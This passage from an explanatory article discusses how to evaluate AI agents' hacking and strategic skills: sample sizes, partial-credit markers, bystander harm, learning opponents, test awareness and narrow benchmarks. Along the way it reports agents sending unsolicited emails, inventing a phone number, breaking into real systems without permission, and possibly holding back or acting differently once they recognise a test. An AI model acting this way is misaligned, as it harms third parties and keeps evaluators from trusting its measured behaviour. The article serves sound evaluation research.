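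Small samples leave many comparisons unsettled. In later tests of The Last Ones, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, confirming the difference would take about 40 attempts per model. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

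Evaluators can learn more from each run by giving partial credit. According to Help Net Security, Irregular hides markers in its targets to detect partial success. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never completes the attack. It is harder to find a similar marker for partial success in winning an ally's trust.

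### Bystanders, changing opponents and recognised tests

More real-world trials also affect more people. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which models pursue open-ended goals together, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In their own App Store test, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. They had stopped two practice runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and they told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them.

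A test of whether a model can deceive suppliers would harm them by design. Researchers could ask them for consent, but people may bargain differently once they know they face an AI, as the group-bargaining experiment with "Human" and "AI" labels suggests.

Opponents who learn also make it hard to give two models the same test. If one model runs a shop in January and another in June, the second faces customers who have already practised on the first. Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because results can vary more between runs of one model than between models. More information also appears online over time, so an agent that takes the same test a year later has an advantage.

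Irregular deals with part of this problem by recording the exact version of every system a model attacks and comparing scores only within the same set of versions. An AI opponent could learn during each run and, unlike a human rival, be reset to the same saved state before the next. Several different AI opponents would be better than identical copies like those in the Diplomacy benchmark.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI have documented this across model generations, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who told their own agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that a success demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew it was being tested. However, a failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have tried its best.

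A model's success in a strategic test can be misleading if the model knows the test isn't real. For example, a model running a simulated bakery might take out a risky loan that it would refuse if it thought the bakery was real, and do well through luck. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one, since it could do so without mentioning it. Researchers could learn more by replaying the same decision with and without the details that reveal the test, such as an implausible company name, and checking whether the model's choice changes.

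### What incidents can show

In 2026, AI agents accessed real computer systems without permission. These incidents show that such break-ins are possible, but they don't replace the realistic tests that researchers lack. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, so researchers can't tell how reliably a system can break in. A single break-in would be a success rate of 33% if there were three attempts, but 0.03% if there were 3,000.

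Failed attempts to break into systems are less likely to attract attention, and the systems that agents do break into may be unusually easy targets. One model may cause more incidents than another only because it has more users or more opportunities. To measure ability, researchers have to choose the targets in advance, give each model the same resources and record every failure.

### The case for many narrow tests

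Given these obstacles, researchers may learn more from many narrow tests than from one realistic one. They can repeat a narrow test hundreds of times, change one condition at a time, and use different tests to cover a wide range of situations. A realistic test covers only one situation, such as running an office shop, which may be no more like a peace negotiation than a card game is.

Narrow tests can also show which skill a model lacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on isolated tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. On avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A single realistic attack could succeed or fail without showing that one skill had improved much more than the other.

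However, high scores on isolated tasks can hide large differences on longer ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95%. If each gets only one try per step, the first completes the whole attack 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the second only 19%. Real attackers can usually try again, so the chances don't simply multiply. Irregular did find smaller differences between the two models it compared on isolated tasks than in the rest of its evaluation.

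Opponents also respond to a whole course of action. A bluff may work in a one-round test but make the other side reject an honest offer a week later. Separate tests of bluffing and bargaining would miss this effect.

Kapoor and colleagues want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them. Narrow tests are better for comparing models, but a few realistic tests can reveal what the narrow ones leave out, such as an illegal onion contract, which few designers of a negotiation benchmark would have thought to include.
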